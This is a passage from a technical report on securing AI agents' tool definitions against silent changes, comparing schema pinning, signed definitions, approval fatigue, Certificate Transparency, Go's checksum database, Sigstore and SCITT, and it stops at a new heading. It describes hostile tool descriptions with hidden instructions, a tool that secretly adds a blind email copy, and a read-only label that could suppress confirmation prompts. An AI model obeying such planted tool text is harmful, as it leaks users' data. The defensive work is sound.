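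A deployer can reduce questions by listing arguments that carry no authority, such as the number of results per page. Guessing which arguments these are from their field names is riskier. An automatic labeller that did so reduced the questions to 413, but it missed about 40% of the arguments with authority in a sample the authors checked by hand.

These figures show that compatible widenings happen in popular servers, but not how common they are across MCP. The sample was not random, and two packages accounted for 62 of the 84 changes that the automatic labeller flagged. The sample also included only servers that run locally, whereas silent changes cause the most trouble on remote servers.

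### What SchemaCaps misses by ignoring descriptions

SchemaCaps accepts any change to a description without asking. Changes to only the description or title caused 807 of the 2,004 questions under full pinning. Accepting these changes is also a serious gap, because a client that relied on SchemaCaps alone would have accepted the hostile descriptions from the server that Fogel described, if the schemas allowed the same values as before.

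The same gap applies to descriptions of individual schema fields, because they do not affect which values a field accepts. A server can also combine a harmful code change with a reworded description or a narrower schema. A full pin would at least alert the deployer that something had changed, while SchemaCaps would not.

The rule covers annotation changes in only one direction. It requires asking for approval again when a server removes a read-only label or adds a destructive one, because the tool is then declared to do more. But as published, it does not require this when a server adds a read-only label, which is the change that could stop Claude from requesting confirmation. A client that uses such labels to decide when to prompt should pin them exactly.

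A deployer could use SchemaCaps for schemas and a hash for descriptions. Based on the pilot's figures, this would produce at least 1,450 questions, eliminating more than half of the reduction in questions compared with full pinning. The combination makes more sense if software screens the changed descriptions first and a person reads only the suspicious ones, which is roughly how OpenAI's daily scan works. This would interrupt people less often, but the automated screen will miss some well-disguised instructions.

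### Signed and versioned definitions

A hash made by the client has the usual weakness of trust on first use, since the first definition may already be false. *ETDI* proposes that providers sign their definitions. Each definition would carry a version number, a list of the permissions the tool needs and the provider's signature. The client would check the signature with the provider's public key, which it might obtain from a trusted registry, and then compare the definition with the one it had approved:

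- If the version and hash both match, the client continues without a question.
- If the version is the same but the hash differs, the client logs possible tampering and asks the user to approve again.
- If the version is newer, the client asks the user to approve it.
- If the version is older, the deployer's policy decides whether to allow it, warn or block it. An attacker might resend an old signed definition because of a known weakness in it.

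The version numbers make a change easier to investigate, because a reviewer can trace it to a particular release and look for the release notes. The signature also prevents someone else from publishing a copy of a well-known tool under the provider's name, provided the client has the right key.

But a provider can also sign a hostile version, and ETDI relies on the user to refuse it when the client asks for approval. The client asks about every new version, including those that only narrow the tool, so if providers follow the versioning rule, ETDI would interrupt users at least as often as a full pin.

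*ETDI* tries to extend protection to the code behind a tool by including a hash of the tool's interface contract, a machine-readable description of the service it calls. If the provider changes the contract, the hash changes and the user must approve the tool again. But the contract lists the requests that the service accepts, and a server can do something different with the same requests. A provider who added a blind copy in the code, as the publisher of postmark-mcp did, would not need to change the contract.

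### Approval fatigue

Asking for approval again helps only if somebody considers the request. SSH users often seem not to, and the evidence on AI agents suggests a similar problem.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described clicking something every ten seconds, which defeated the purpose of using a faster tool.

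People may overstate their own care, so the real figures could be worse. The sample also may not represent agent users in general, because the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and online forums. Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not prove inattention, because a perfectly careful user would approve the same share if 93% of the requests were reasonable.

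These prompts concern single actions, such as deleting a file, rather than changed tool definitions, but the survey gives some reason to think rare prompts work better. Of the respondents, 63.6% said they looked more closely at requests they did not expect, and 76.6% said the same of requests to write, delete or gain more privileges. A prompt about a changed tool would stand out if it appeared twice a year, but not if it appeared with every update.

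Agent products have not solved this problem. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 production systems as of April 2026 in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent was working, and none adjusted its prompts to the risk of the action. A request to reorganise a login module could produce dozens of prompts. Users can usually stop the prompts by choosing "always allow", but Wang and colleagues point out that this quietly widens what the agent may do. A permission tied to the tool's name, as in VS Code, also covers later versions that the user has never seen.

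### Asking less often, or asking someone else

SchemaCaps reduces the number of questions by asking only when the visible schema gives the agent more authority. However, its designers write that 645 questions in 21 months "still invite rubber-stamping", and they have not yet tested how many of the questions real users would find unnecessary.

A company can also send the question to a review queue instead of to the person using the agent. The reviewer would see the old and new definitions, the version numbers and all the changes from one release together. A user who is trying to send an email mostly wants to dismiss the prompt, while a reviewer has time to investigate the release.

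A queue works well if the agent can keep working while a change awaits review, as it can when the change is compatible. The client keeps showing the model the old definition and rejects calls that the old schema would not allow, and the server still accepts the old calls. In the pilot, this would have been possible for 580 of the 1,197 schema changes, including all 412 compatible widenings. The company's assistant could keep sending emails without the `bcc` field until somebody reviewed the change. OpenAI relies on the same compatibility when it holds back a flagged update, and asks developers to keep their servers compatible with the approved schemas until the new ones go live. If an update breaks old calls, the tool may stop working until the reviewer decides, so those changes should go to the front of the queue.

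The remaining option is to decide by written policy. Since June 2026, administrators of ChatGPT's business versions have been able to set whether apps ask permission by default every time, before any change, or only before important changes. *ETDI* proposes a more detailed version, in which a policy engine (a program that applies written rules) evaluates each call using context such as the user, the time and earlier actions. A rule that `bcc` must be empty or contain a company address would make Friday's change harmless without requiring anyone's approval.

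There is some evidence against relying on policies that users write themselves. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies the participants wrote blocked less overreach than asking them to approve each action or having a model review it. When participants could set standing rules, they mostly chose "ask", so they still had to decide while they were busy. Most of the overreach went ahead because a person had explicitly approved it.

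This result is probably weaker evidence about policies written by a company's security staff, who know the systems and do not have to finish the user's task. But they can still only restrict the fields and values they think of. A rule about `to` did not cover `bcc`, so a policy should reject any field it does not mention until someone has reviewed the new definition.

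## Public logs: how Certificate Transparency detects what pins cannot

A pin helps only a client that already has the right key on record. Under Certificate Transparency (CT), certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue to public lists called transparency logs, where site owners can look for certificates they never requested. A bank can then discover a fraudulent certificate for its website even if the attacker uses it on a single customer who has never visited the site before.

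CT also lets the company that owns a domain judge whether a certificate is legitimate. The company should know which certificates it has ordered, whereas an SSH user who sees an unfamiliar key can rarely tell whether to trust it.

According to transparency.dev, the project's website, Google launched the first log in March 2013, about a year and a half after the DigiNotar break-in. A log's operator could help an attacker by quietly deleting an entry, so CT stores entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that exposes deletions.

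### A Merkle tree with eight entries

To build a Merkle tree, the operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. This last hash is the root. For eight certificates, c1 to c8, the tree looks like this:

```
                     root
               /              \
         h1234                  h5678
        /     \                /     \
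     h12       h34          h56       h78
    /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Here h1 is the hash of c1, h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 joined, and so on. A change to c3 would alter h3, h34, h1234 and the root. The operator regularly signs the root together with the number of entries. The result, called a signed tree head, commits the operator to the log's exact contents at that size (agwa.name, *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, 2021).

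An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log without requiring anyone to download the rest. Suppose a client has c3 and the signed root. The operator sends three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The client then:

1. hashes c3 to get h3;
2. combines h3 with h4 to get h34;
3. combines h12 with h34 to get h1234;
4. combines h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with the signed root.

If they match, c3 is in the tree, because nobody knows a practical way to find other hashes that lead to the same root.

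Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For a log with about a million (2^20) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. For a billion entries, it would need 30 hashes.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier tree head. Suppose the client saved the root when the log had six entries, so that root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The operator now sends h1234, h56 and h78. The client hashes the first two together and checks that the result matches the saved root. It then hashes h56 with h78 to get h5678, hashes h1234 with that, and checks that the result matches the new root. Both calculations use the same h1234 and h56, so the first six entries must be the same in both versions. If the operator had replaced c3, no value of h1234 would produce both roots.

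### From certificate to complaint

The logs are one part of a longer process, which agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) outlines:

1. The certificate authority writes a precertificate, containing the details of the certificate it intends to issue, and submits it to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a promise to add the certificate to its tree within a fixed time, typically 24 hours.
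3. The authority puts the SCTs into the final certificate and gives it to the site's owner.
4. A visitor's browser checks the SCTs and refuses to load the site if there are too few.
5. A monitor, which is a program that reads the logs, downloads the new entries and alerts owners to certificates for their domains.
6. An owner who finds an unknown certificate asks the authority to revoke it and can complain to browser makers, who may stop trusting the authority.

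Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two SCTs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and three for a longer one. The SCTs must come from different logs, run by at least two operators.

A promise is weaker evidence than an inclusion proof, but it lets the authority issue a certificate without waiting for the logs to update their trees. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, Google made several technical compromises to get authorities to adopt CT, because Chrome could not reject unlogged certificates until few sites still used them. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, found no browser that checks inclusion itself, because querying a log about a certificate is slow and reveals which site the user is visiting.

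With CT, browsers would have rejected the DigiNotar intruder's google.com certificate unless it had SCTs. To get them, the intruder would have had to submit the certificate to the logs, where Google could have seen it within about a day instead of learning about it weeks later from a Gmail user who reported a warning.

### Detection after the fact

CT does not prevent an attack. Logs accept certificates without checking whether the domain's owner approved them, so a browser will accept a fraudulent certificate that has valid SCTs. Visitors remain exposed until somebody notices the entry and the authority or browser makers block the certificate, or until it expires.

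CT also protects only software that requires SCTs. In *The Certificate Transparency Visibility Gap*, Ristic (2026) notes that the main industry rules for issuing certificates do not require logging. An authority can therefore issue an unlogged certificate that works everywhere except in programs that enforce CT. Some customers wanted unlogged certificates because the logs would reveal the names of unannounced products or internal systems. DigiCert allowed them until June 2026, when it planned to start logging all its new public certificates.

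An agent's client is not a browser, so a deployer should not assume that its networking software checks for SCTs. That check determines whether the client benefits from CT when it connects to a remote tool.

### Symantec: the logs lead to a penalty

In September 2015, Google found a log entry for a google.com certificate that it had never requested. Symantec, then a major certificate authority, had issued it. The entry existed because Chrome had required authorities since January to log Extended Validation certificates, which involve a stricter identity check. According to Google's history of Chrome's rules, this case led Chrome to require Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

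Treitz describes the case as a success for CT because the logs revealed several rogue certificates and showed who had issued them. In 2017, Google announced a plan to stop trusting Symantec's certificates altogether. Chrome extended the logging requirement to all other new public certificates in April 2018.

### Fina: eighteen months in plain sight

Cloudflare runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into network addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for this address without Cloudflare's permission. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Fina submitted the certificates to public logs, but Cloudflare didn't learn of them until September 2025.

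Somebody posted about a certificate on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September. Cloudflare then received two reports through its programme for reporting security flaws and misjudged both. Its staff noticed a message on a mailing list on 3 September and declared an incident about an hour later. Zhang (2025) found in *Incident Report* that three of the certificates were still valid that day. Fina revoked them the next morning.

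Fina said that the certificates were internal tests in which someone had entered the wrong address, and that it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not verify that the keys were destroyed, but it found no evidence of an attack. Fina had revoked four of the certificates within five minutes of their becoming valid, which fits its account, but another remained valid for more than three months. The certificates endangered only software that trusted Fina, which was on Microsoft's list of trusted authorities but not on those of Chrome, Apple, Mozilla or Android.

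Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, since it operates logs and runs a monitor that alerts its customers. It gives three reasons why it didn't:

- Its alert system did not cover certificates for network addresses, only those for domain names.
- It had not built good enough filters for its own alerts, and it had too many legitimate certificates for staff to review by hand.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all its domains.

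The last two are examples of the false-alarm problem SSH users face. Publishing the certificates made detection possible, but Cloudflare still had to separate 12 bad entries from a huge number of good ones.

Cloudflare also calls the detection lucky. Most programs that use its address service do not require SCTs, so Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs and they would still have worked in programs that trusted Fina.

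### How much monitors miss

Few site owners can read the logs themselves. ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search* counts 84 active logs, and 127.4 billion entries across active and older logs. SSLMate, which runs the monitor Cert Spotter, needs a 51-terabyte database for the contents. Even in 2018, a site owner would have had to download about 5 million records, or 28 GB, a day to follow the smallest adequate set of logs, according to *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019).

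Most owners therefore rely on a monitoring service. Li and colleagues searched five of these services for certificates belonging to 6,000 websites, and none returned a complete set for every site.

In *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) report a longer test of six services. They searched for 3,996 domains every day for 52 days in early 2020 and combined the results into a reference set of 964,050 certificates. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

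| Monitor | Certificates missing from at least one search | Certificates missing from every search |
|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0% |
| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| SSLMate | 32.2% | 0% |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% |

The first column makes some monitors look worse than they were because it includes certificates that appeared late. Nearly all of these turned up within two days at Google and SSLMate and within six days at crt.sh. Most of SSLMate's missing certificates were missing because the search returned an error message, so a user would have known to try again.

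The second column is more worrying because an owner could search every day and never see the certificate. Entrust returned at most 5,000 results per search, and Facebook lost certificates when its results ran over several pages. The figures in both columns may be too low because the reference set leaves out any certificate that all six monitors missed.

An attacker can exploit such faults. Entrust's search treated capital and small letters as different, although browsers do not. An attacker with a fraudulent certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" could have used it against Facebook's visitors, and a search for the ordinary spelling would not have found it.

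These measurements are almost seven years old, and Sun and colleagues told the operators about the faults, so the figures do not describe today's monitors. But an owner can easily test a monitor by ordering a legitimate certificate and waiting for the alert. If Cloudflare had done this for 1.1.1.1, it would have discovered that its system ignored network addresses.

### Logs that show different trees

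A dishonest log operator can hide a fraudulent certificate in two ways. It can issue an SCT and never add the certificate to the tree. It can also equivocate, maintaining two trees and showing the one containing the certificate only to the victim. The victim and the monitor can each verify that the tree they see has only grown, so they will discover the equivocation only if they compare tree heads.

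Browsers therefore require SCTs from more than one log operator. Treitz found that each major browser trusts only seven or eight operators, so an attacker needs the help of a certificate authority and two of these operators. This makes an attack difficult, but it also makes users depend on a small group of companies that Google largely chooses.

#### Gossip and auditing

In gossip, clients pass the tree heads they have seen to each other or to a monitor. This would expose equivocation, but browsers have no standard way to contact one another, and Treitz notes that no browser adopted the proposal. *Fortress* (2026) suggests using existing relationships instead, such as the contact lists in a messaging app.

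Chrome has a narrower check called SCT auditing. Users who opt in send Google a random sample of the certificates and SCTs they encounter, and Google checks that the logs contain them. This reduces users' privacy, since each certificate names a site the user visited.

As with changed SSH keys, a wider attack is more likely to be noticed. If Google audits one in 10,000 of these users' connections (an illustrative rate), an attacker who intercepts 50,000 of them has a 99.3% chance of being caught, while one who intercepts ten has a 0.1% chance.

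#### Witnesses

*Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* from transparency.dev describes how an independent witness can stop equivocation before a client accepts the tree. The witness remembers the last tree head it signed for a log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness checks the consistency proof and adds its own signature, called a cosignature, only if the new tree extends the old one. An honest witness therefore cannot cosign two conflicting trees.

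Suppose clients require cosignatures from 10 of 15 witnesses. Two conflicting trees would need 20 cosignatures in total, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both. In general, if clients require k of M witnesses, the operator needs at least 2k − M dishonest witnesses to get both trees accepted. This protection holds only if clients and monitors rely on the same witnesses. Otherwise the operator could show one tree to the clients' witnesses and another to the monitors'. Witnesses also don't check whether the entries are legitimate, so the owner still needs a monitor.

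Witnessing is not yet part of the ordinary certificate system. Chrome's policy requires SCTs but does not mention cosignatures. The Google team that maintains the company's CT logs runs witnesses for development and staging, but transparency.dev lists its production witness as in preparation. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* likewise lists a testing and a staging witness alongside its logs. Volunteers also host 15 small devices called ArmoredWitnesses, but one Google team is responsible for all of them, which makes them less independent of one another. The logs that the ArmoredWitness project names mostly record software rather than website certificates.

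Merkle Tree Certificates, a planned replacement for today's certificates, would build in cosigning. An authority adds each certificate to a log as part of issuing it, and the browser receives proof that the certificate is in the log instead of a promise to add it. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) presents them mainly as a way to avoid the large signatures needed to resist quantum computers. Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, expects them in production by roughly the end of 2027. Apple's new policy requires three cosignatures, according to Ivezic (2026), in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*.

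### Who can be blamed for what

When a browser accepts a fraudulent certificate, the fault may lie with the certificate authority, a log or a monitor. Treitz used Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols, to determine when the evidence identifies the party at fault without implicating an innocent one.

| System | Who has to be honest | Whom the evidence can identify |
|---|---|---|
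| Ordinary CT | The logs and the monitor | The authority |
| CT with SCT auditing | The monitor | The authority and the log |
| CT with gossip | The monitor | The log; the authority only if the logs are honest |
| SCT auditing with receipts | Nobody in advance | The authority, the log and the monitor |

In ordinary CT, a dishonest log can protect a dishonest authority by hiding a certificate from the monitor, which then has no evidence against either.

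Auditing solves this because the browser sends the monitor the certificate along with the SCTs. The authority's signature shows who issued the certificate, and an SCT without a matching log entry shows that the log failed to add the certificate as promised. Gossip passes on only tree heads, so the monitor can tell that the log has shown different trees but, without the certificate, cannot tell whether an authority did anything wrong. A dishonest log could even make a harmless certificate look suspicious by hiding it.

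The last row is an idea that Treitz tested but did not develop into a full proposal. The monitor would give browsers a signed receipt for the version of the log it had seen. If a site's owner later found a fraudulent certificate in use, the receipt could show that the monitor had seen the certificate and had not reported it.

These results hold only for certificates that somebody checks, and only if the monitor knows which ones are genuine. A company that monitors its own domains can know this. It is harder for Google's auditing service, which receives certificates for other people's sites. In the Fina case, the evidence immediately showed which authority was responsible, and the delay occurred because nobody had checked it.

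### Why a broken log does not lock visitors out

Under HPKP, the web's withdrawn system of pins declared by site owners, a site that lost its keys could become unreachable for months. Failures in CT do much less damage. On 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter calculated a root for the log Yeti 2022 that did not match the signed one. A single bit had flipped in the hash of one entry, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. Signing a corrected root would have contradicted the one already signed, and the operator could not find a certificate to fit the wrong hash. The log could not be repaired, but websites kept working.

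They kept working because browsers plan for such failures. Chrome requires at least one SCT from a log that it currently approves, but the others can come from logs that have since been retired. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. Only one resulted from a security compromise, and most of the others came from how operators had built or configured their software. Chrome also stops enforcing CT if it has not received an updated list of logs for 70 days, so an outdated browser can still reach websites but without CT's protection.

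Mistakes by certificate authorities can still cause a site's visitors to see an error page. In December 2025, the operator of Cert Spotter found 16 authorities issuing certificates that some or all major browsers rejected. All 16 had relied on logs that not every browser recognised yet, and two had also copied some SCTs incorrectly. The owner of an affected site could fix the problem by installing a correct certificate, which was not enough to fix a pinning mistake under HPKP.

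Other programs can break if their developers copy Chrome's list of logs and never update it. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* describes a frozen list that Google offers these developers as a stopgap, but the list includes two imitation logs whose private keys are public, so anyone can make a certificate pass the check. A developer who adds CT to an agent's client therefore has to keep the list up to date and decide whether the client should stop connecting or skip the CT check when updates fail.

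## Logs and signatures for packages, tools and models

A deployer who pins a package by its hash will notice if the file changes. But many programs request dependencies by version name, and whoever controls the project can often attach that name to different code. Public logs can help, as they do with certificates, by recording the exact contents that belong to each name.

### Names that move and hashes that do not

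GitHub Actions is a service that runs automated jobs, such as testing a program whenever its code changes. A job can borrow ready-made steps, also called actions, from other people's projects. Its author can specify the version in two ways:

```
uses: tj-actions/changed-files@v45
uses: tj-actions/changed-files@<full commit hash>
```

The first line uses a tag, a label that the project's owner can move from one version of the code to another. The second uses the hash of a commit, a saved state of the project, so it always refers to the same code.

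In March 2025, an attacker pointed the tags v1 through v45.0.7 of tj-actions/changed-files at a single malicious commit, according to *CVE-2025-30066 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database. Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks, says the attacker disguised the commit as the work of a program that updates dependencies and added it to a real proposal from that program. The project then merged the proposal automatically.

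The malicious code took passwords and access keys from the memory of the machine running the job and printed them in the job's log. An advisory on Ecosyste.ms puts the number of affected projects at over 23,000, but the secrets became public only where the logs were public. The attacker may have got in through a second compromised action, according to a 2025 alert from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Even users of old releases that they had already reviewed received the new code, unless they had specified an earlier commit hash.

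A year later, on 19 March 2026, another attacker did the same to trivy-action, which scans software for security flaws, pointing 76 of its 77 version tags to malicious code. That code ran first and then let the scan proceed, so the jobs looked normal. Eclipse Foundation's *Stop trusting mutable references* recommends commit hashes in response, but a hash of an action does not cover code that the action downloads while it runs. The same piece cites a BoostSecurity finding that 32% of the most popular actions download changeable code in this way.

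The foundation also suggests waiting seven days before adopting a new version, except for security fixes. This delay would have protected users from the hostile tj-actions release, which lasted two days, but only if they already used commit hashes. It would have been too short to protect users from the hostile skills on skills.sh, which stayed up for three weeks.

People who run open models on their own machines face the same choice. Hugging Face, the best-known public collection of models, keeps each one in a Git repository. A program that requests a model only by name normally gets the latest version. It can also specify a branch, a tag or a commit hash, but only a commit hash always refers to the same files. The hash covers the weights, the settings and any program code in the repository, all of which can affect an agent's behaviour. A deployer who rents a model cannot pin it this way,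 because the provider controls which model an endpoint serves, even under a dated name.

### Go's checksum database

A stored hash does not protect the first download. The programming language Go keeps the hashes of a project's dependencies in a file called `go.sum`. Cox and Valsorda (2019), in *Proposal*, compare this to trust on first use in SSH, but point out that developers download new versions far more often than they connect to unknown servers, so they are unprotected more often. They proposed a public log of hashes for all public Go modules (packages of Go code), which Go now uses.

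When a developer adds a new version of a module, the process works like this:

1. The `go` command sends the module's name and version to the checksum database.
2. If nobody has requested that version before, the database downloads it, hashes it and adds the hash to its log.
3. The database returns the entry with a signed tree head. The `go` command checks that the entry is in the log and that the log extends the version it saw last time.
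4. The `go` command downloads the module, hashes it and compares the result with the entry.

The `go` command stops if the hashes differ or the database does not respond. If it continued without a response, an attacker could avoid the check by blocking the connection. Browsers accept a log's promise to add a certificate, but the `go` command verifies the Merkle proof itself. Verifying the proof is practical because the command contacts the database only when a developer adds or updates a dependency.

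Module authors do not need signing keys. Cox and Valsorda define a correct download as the same code that everyone else gets, so the Go module log directly addresses equivocation. Google, which operates the log, could still try to show one victim a false version. It would have to keep showing that version to the victim and never to anyone else, because the `go` command would notice if the two versions were inconsistent. Clients can also fetch the log through another organisation's server and compare the copies.

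Since 2020, the operator of the certificate monitor Cert Spotter has monitored the log with a program called Source Spotter, which checks that the database never publishes two hashes for the same version. agwa.name's *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025) describes how the operator also rebuilt 2,672 copies of Go's own programming tools from source code. After the program removed Apple-specific signatures that only Google could produce, every copy matched its published hash. This is unusually strong evidence that the published files correspond to the source code. But the operator writes that such measures "mean nothing if no one is checking", and this checking depends on a volunteer.

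### A bad version that the system preserved

Permanent records can also help an attacker. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) describes a malicious copy of BoltDB, a widely used database module for Go. The attacker published it under the similar name `boltdb-go/bolt`, with hidden code that let an outsider run commands on the user's computer. In November 2021, Google's module mirror, which stores copies of modules for faster and more reliable downloads, saved the malicious version. The attacker then changed the version's tag on GitHub to point to clean code. Anyone who inspected the project on GitHub saw the clean code, but the `go` command kept downloading the malicious version from the mirror.

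Boychenko's company, Socket, disclosed the deception in February 2025, more than three years later. The next day, Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2025) listed all versions of the module as malicious.

In *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules*, Valsorda, who helped design the database, disputes that the mirror was the weak point. He blames reviewers' reliance on GitHub's website, which does not show a module's verified contents. His argument is convincing, because the database worked as promised. Every user got the same code, and a `go` command that fetched the altered tag directly from GitHub would have reported a mismatch. Boychenko also considers fixed versions a net benefit for security. But users had no reason to suspect that the code on GitHub differed from the code they were installing.

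A log of agent tools would therefore need to let reviewers see the exact contents behind each entry. It would also need a separate list of known bad versions, since nobody can delete an entry. For example, the Go database still contains version 1.9.2rc2 of the Go tools, which Google released by mistake under an invalid version number.

### Sigstore: an identity in place of a long-lived key

Go's database shows that everyone gets the same code, but not who published it. Sigstore, a free signing service for software, records the publisher's identity without requiring them to protect a private key for years.

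A publisher, or the automated job that builds its package, logs in with an existing account, such as one at GitHub. The signing program creates a temporary key pair, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the public key to that account. The program signs the package, records the signature in a public log called Rekor and discards the private key. A signed timestamp lets users confirm that the package was signed while the certificate was valid.

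The user then checks for an expected identity, such as a particular GitHub project and build job, instead of a particular key. The publisher has no permanent key to lose, so this avoids the lockouts that key pinning caused on the web. The risk moves to the account, because someone who takes over the publisher's GitHub project can obtain valid certificates in its name.

The program rekor-monitor is meant to reveal such takeovers. It checks that the log has only grown and searches it for a given identity, according to Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs*. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) gives the example of a Python developer whose packages come from a GitHub project. If an intruder publishes a release through that project, the monitor finds a signature the developer did not expect and sends an alert. Trail of Bits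 offers the monitor as a ready-made GitHub job. As of December 2025, a hosted service where maintainers could sign up for alerts on a web page was still a next step.

The alert goes to the person whose identity appears in the log. This would not have helped with postmark-mcp, because its publisher was the attacker and would have received notice of their own release. The real company, Postmark, would have had to search for packages using its name.

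An intruder could also steal only the password for uploading packages and publish a release without a Sigstore signature. That release would create no log entry and cause no alert. The system works only if clients reject unsigned releases from publishers who normally sign.

### Signing model files

A model usually consists of many files, some several gigabytes. To sign it, the publisher hashes each file, lists the names and hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. The tool can use Sigstore identities or ordinary keys. A user can hash the files again and check them against the manifest to see whether any are missing or altered.

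This check protects against a changed download, such as weights that someone has replaced on a mirror site. It does not show how the publisher trained the model. It also requires access to the files, so users of a remote model endpoint cannot perform it.

### SCITT: one format for many kinds of statement

Go, Sigstore and Certificate Transparency each use their own formats. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, has defined a common architecture called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), describes it.

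Suppose the provider of an email tool wants to publish a new version. It signs a statement containing the tool's name, version and hash, and sends this to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, its rules for which statements it accepts. It then adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, a signed proof that the log contains the statement. The provider can deliver this receipt with the tool. A client that knows the service's public key can verify the receipt offline, without revealing which tools its owner uses.

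Other parties can also log statements about the same tool. One security company could log that it had reviewed the version with a given hash and found no hidden instructions, and another could log that it disagreed. These statements could help a deployer decide whether a change matters, which a log of hashes alone cannot do. The service must also log its own policy, so that an auditor can check whether the service followed the rules that applied at the time.

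Birkholz and colleagues note that registration proves who made a statement but does not prove that the statement is true. A provider can also register some statements and withhold others, so they advise users not to accept a signed statement without a receipt from a service the users trust. The standard does not cover how interested parties learn of a new statement. A deployer who wants an alert when a tool changes therefore still needs a monitor.

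### What a log of tool definitions would need

An MCP server can change its tools without publishing a package, and the public MCP registry does not store tool definitions. Shen and colleagues list signed definitions, stored hashes and transparency logs among the protections that MCP lacks. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, suggests a transparency log for them, but has not tested one. Existing systems supply most of the parts for the following design:

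1. *The publisher writes each definition in a canonical form and hashes it.* A client that makes its own pins can choose any form, but here every publisher and client must use the same one and include the same fields. Hashing each tool separately would let a client check a list that omits tools its owner has no permission to use.
2. *The publisher signs the hash, the server's address, the tool's name and a version number.* Users need the version number because a SCITT service does not guarantee that its log follows the order in which publishers signed their statements.
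3. *A log records the signed definition and returns a receipt.* The server sends the receipt with its tool list.
4. *The client checks the signature, the receipt and the hash before the model reads the definition.* It rejects any definition without a valid receipt. It also compares the definition with the one its deployer approved, since a logged change can still be unwelcome.
5. *A monitor compares each version with the last.* It alerts the publisher to a version that it did not release, and alerts deployers to changes such as a new `bcc` field.
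6. *Clients report definitions that fail the check.* The publisher's signature matters here, because without it a server could deny having sent the definition.

The log should allow only one definition for each version of a tool, just as Go's database allows only one hash per module version. To give one customer a different definition, a provider would then have to log it as a separate version, which the monitor could see, or send it without a receipt, which the client would reject.

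Some tool definitions are hard to log publicly because they might include private details, such as the names of a customer's projects. The publisher could log only the hash, but the monitor could then detect that the definition had changed without being able to read the change.

Several proposals cover parts of this design. In *InterSAGE* (2026), as in *ETDI*, the provider signs the tool's description. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a system already in production that admits only servers with a signed clearance, restricts each one to a list of approved tools and keeps an audit log. Hashes link the log's entries so that later edits are detectable. The paper leaves separate clearances for individual tools and a way to revoke clearances to future work.

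| Part | Where it already works | What MCP tools still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical definition | Individual clients and scanners | One form shared by publishers and clients |
| Publisher's signature | Packages signed with Sigstore | A signature requirement; *InterSAGE* and *ETDI* are proposals |
| Public log and receipts | Go modules and website certificates | A log of tool definitions; Sohail proposes one |
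| Check by the client | The `go` command | Clients that reject unlogged definitions |
| Monitor | Source Spotter and rekor-monitor | A monitor that compares tool definitions |
| Reports from clients | Certificate audits in Chrome | A reporting format and somebody to receive the reports |

The log would be tiny compared with the certificate logs. If 20,000 servers each offered ten tools, logging one version of every tool would take 200,000 entries, and an inclusion proof would need 18 hashes, or 576 bytes.

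A public log would also let outside monitors read tool definitions without an account on each server. In June 2025, Sohail tried to contact 179 remote MCP servers and reached 76, of which 63 (83%) required a login before listing their tools. That share partly reflects the sample, which came mostly from Smithery, a hosting platform whose gateway enforces logins. Of the servers reached, 53 of the 56 on Smithery required a login, compared with 10 of the 20 from the official registry.

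### Signing each call instead of the tool

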